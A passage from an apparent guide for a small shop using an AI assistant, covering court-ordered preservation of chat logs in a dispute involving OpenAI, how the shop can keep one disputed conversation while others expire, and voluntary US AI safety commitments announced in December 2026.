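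The obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and to keep preserving data from accounts that the publishers identified. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Most of the people who wrote those chats had no part in the dispute. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

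A judge can therefore suspend the shop's plan to delete conversations after 30 days. Never storing the text is safer, though a court might order the shop to start keeping records. In an ordinary dispute, the shop can respond more narrowly. If the customer with the burned hand threatens to sue, it should keep her conversation, the log entries and the version of the prompt in use, and let the other 49,999 conversations from that day expire as usual. To do this, it needs a way to exempt one conversation from deletion without switching off deletion for everyone.

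### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The commitments are voluntary, and the shop is not a party to them. If its model supplier is one of the six and shares the results of an outside audit, the shop may learn something about how that company manages its models. The shop would still have to check its own prompts, refund tool and logs.
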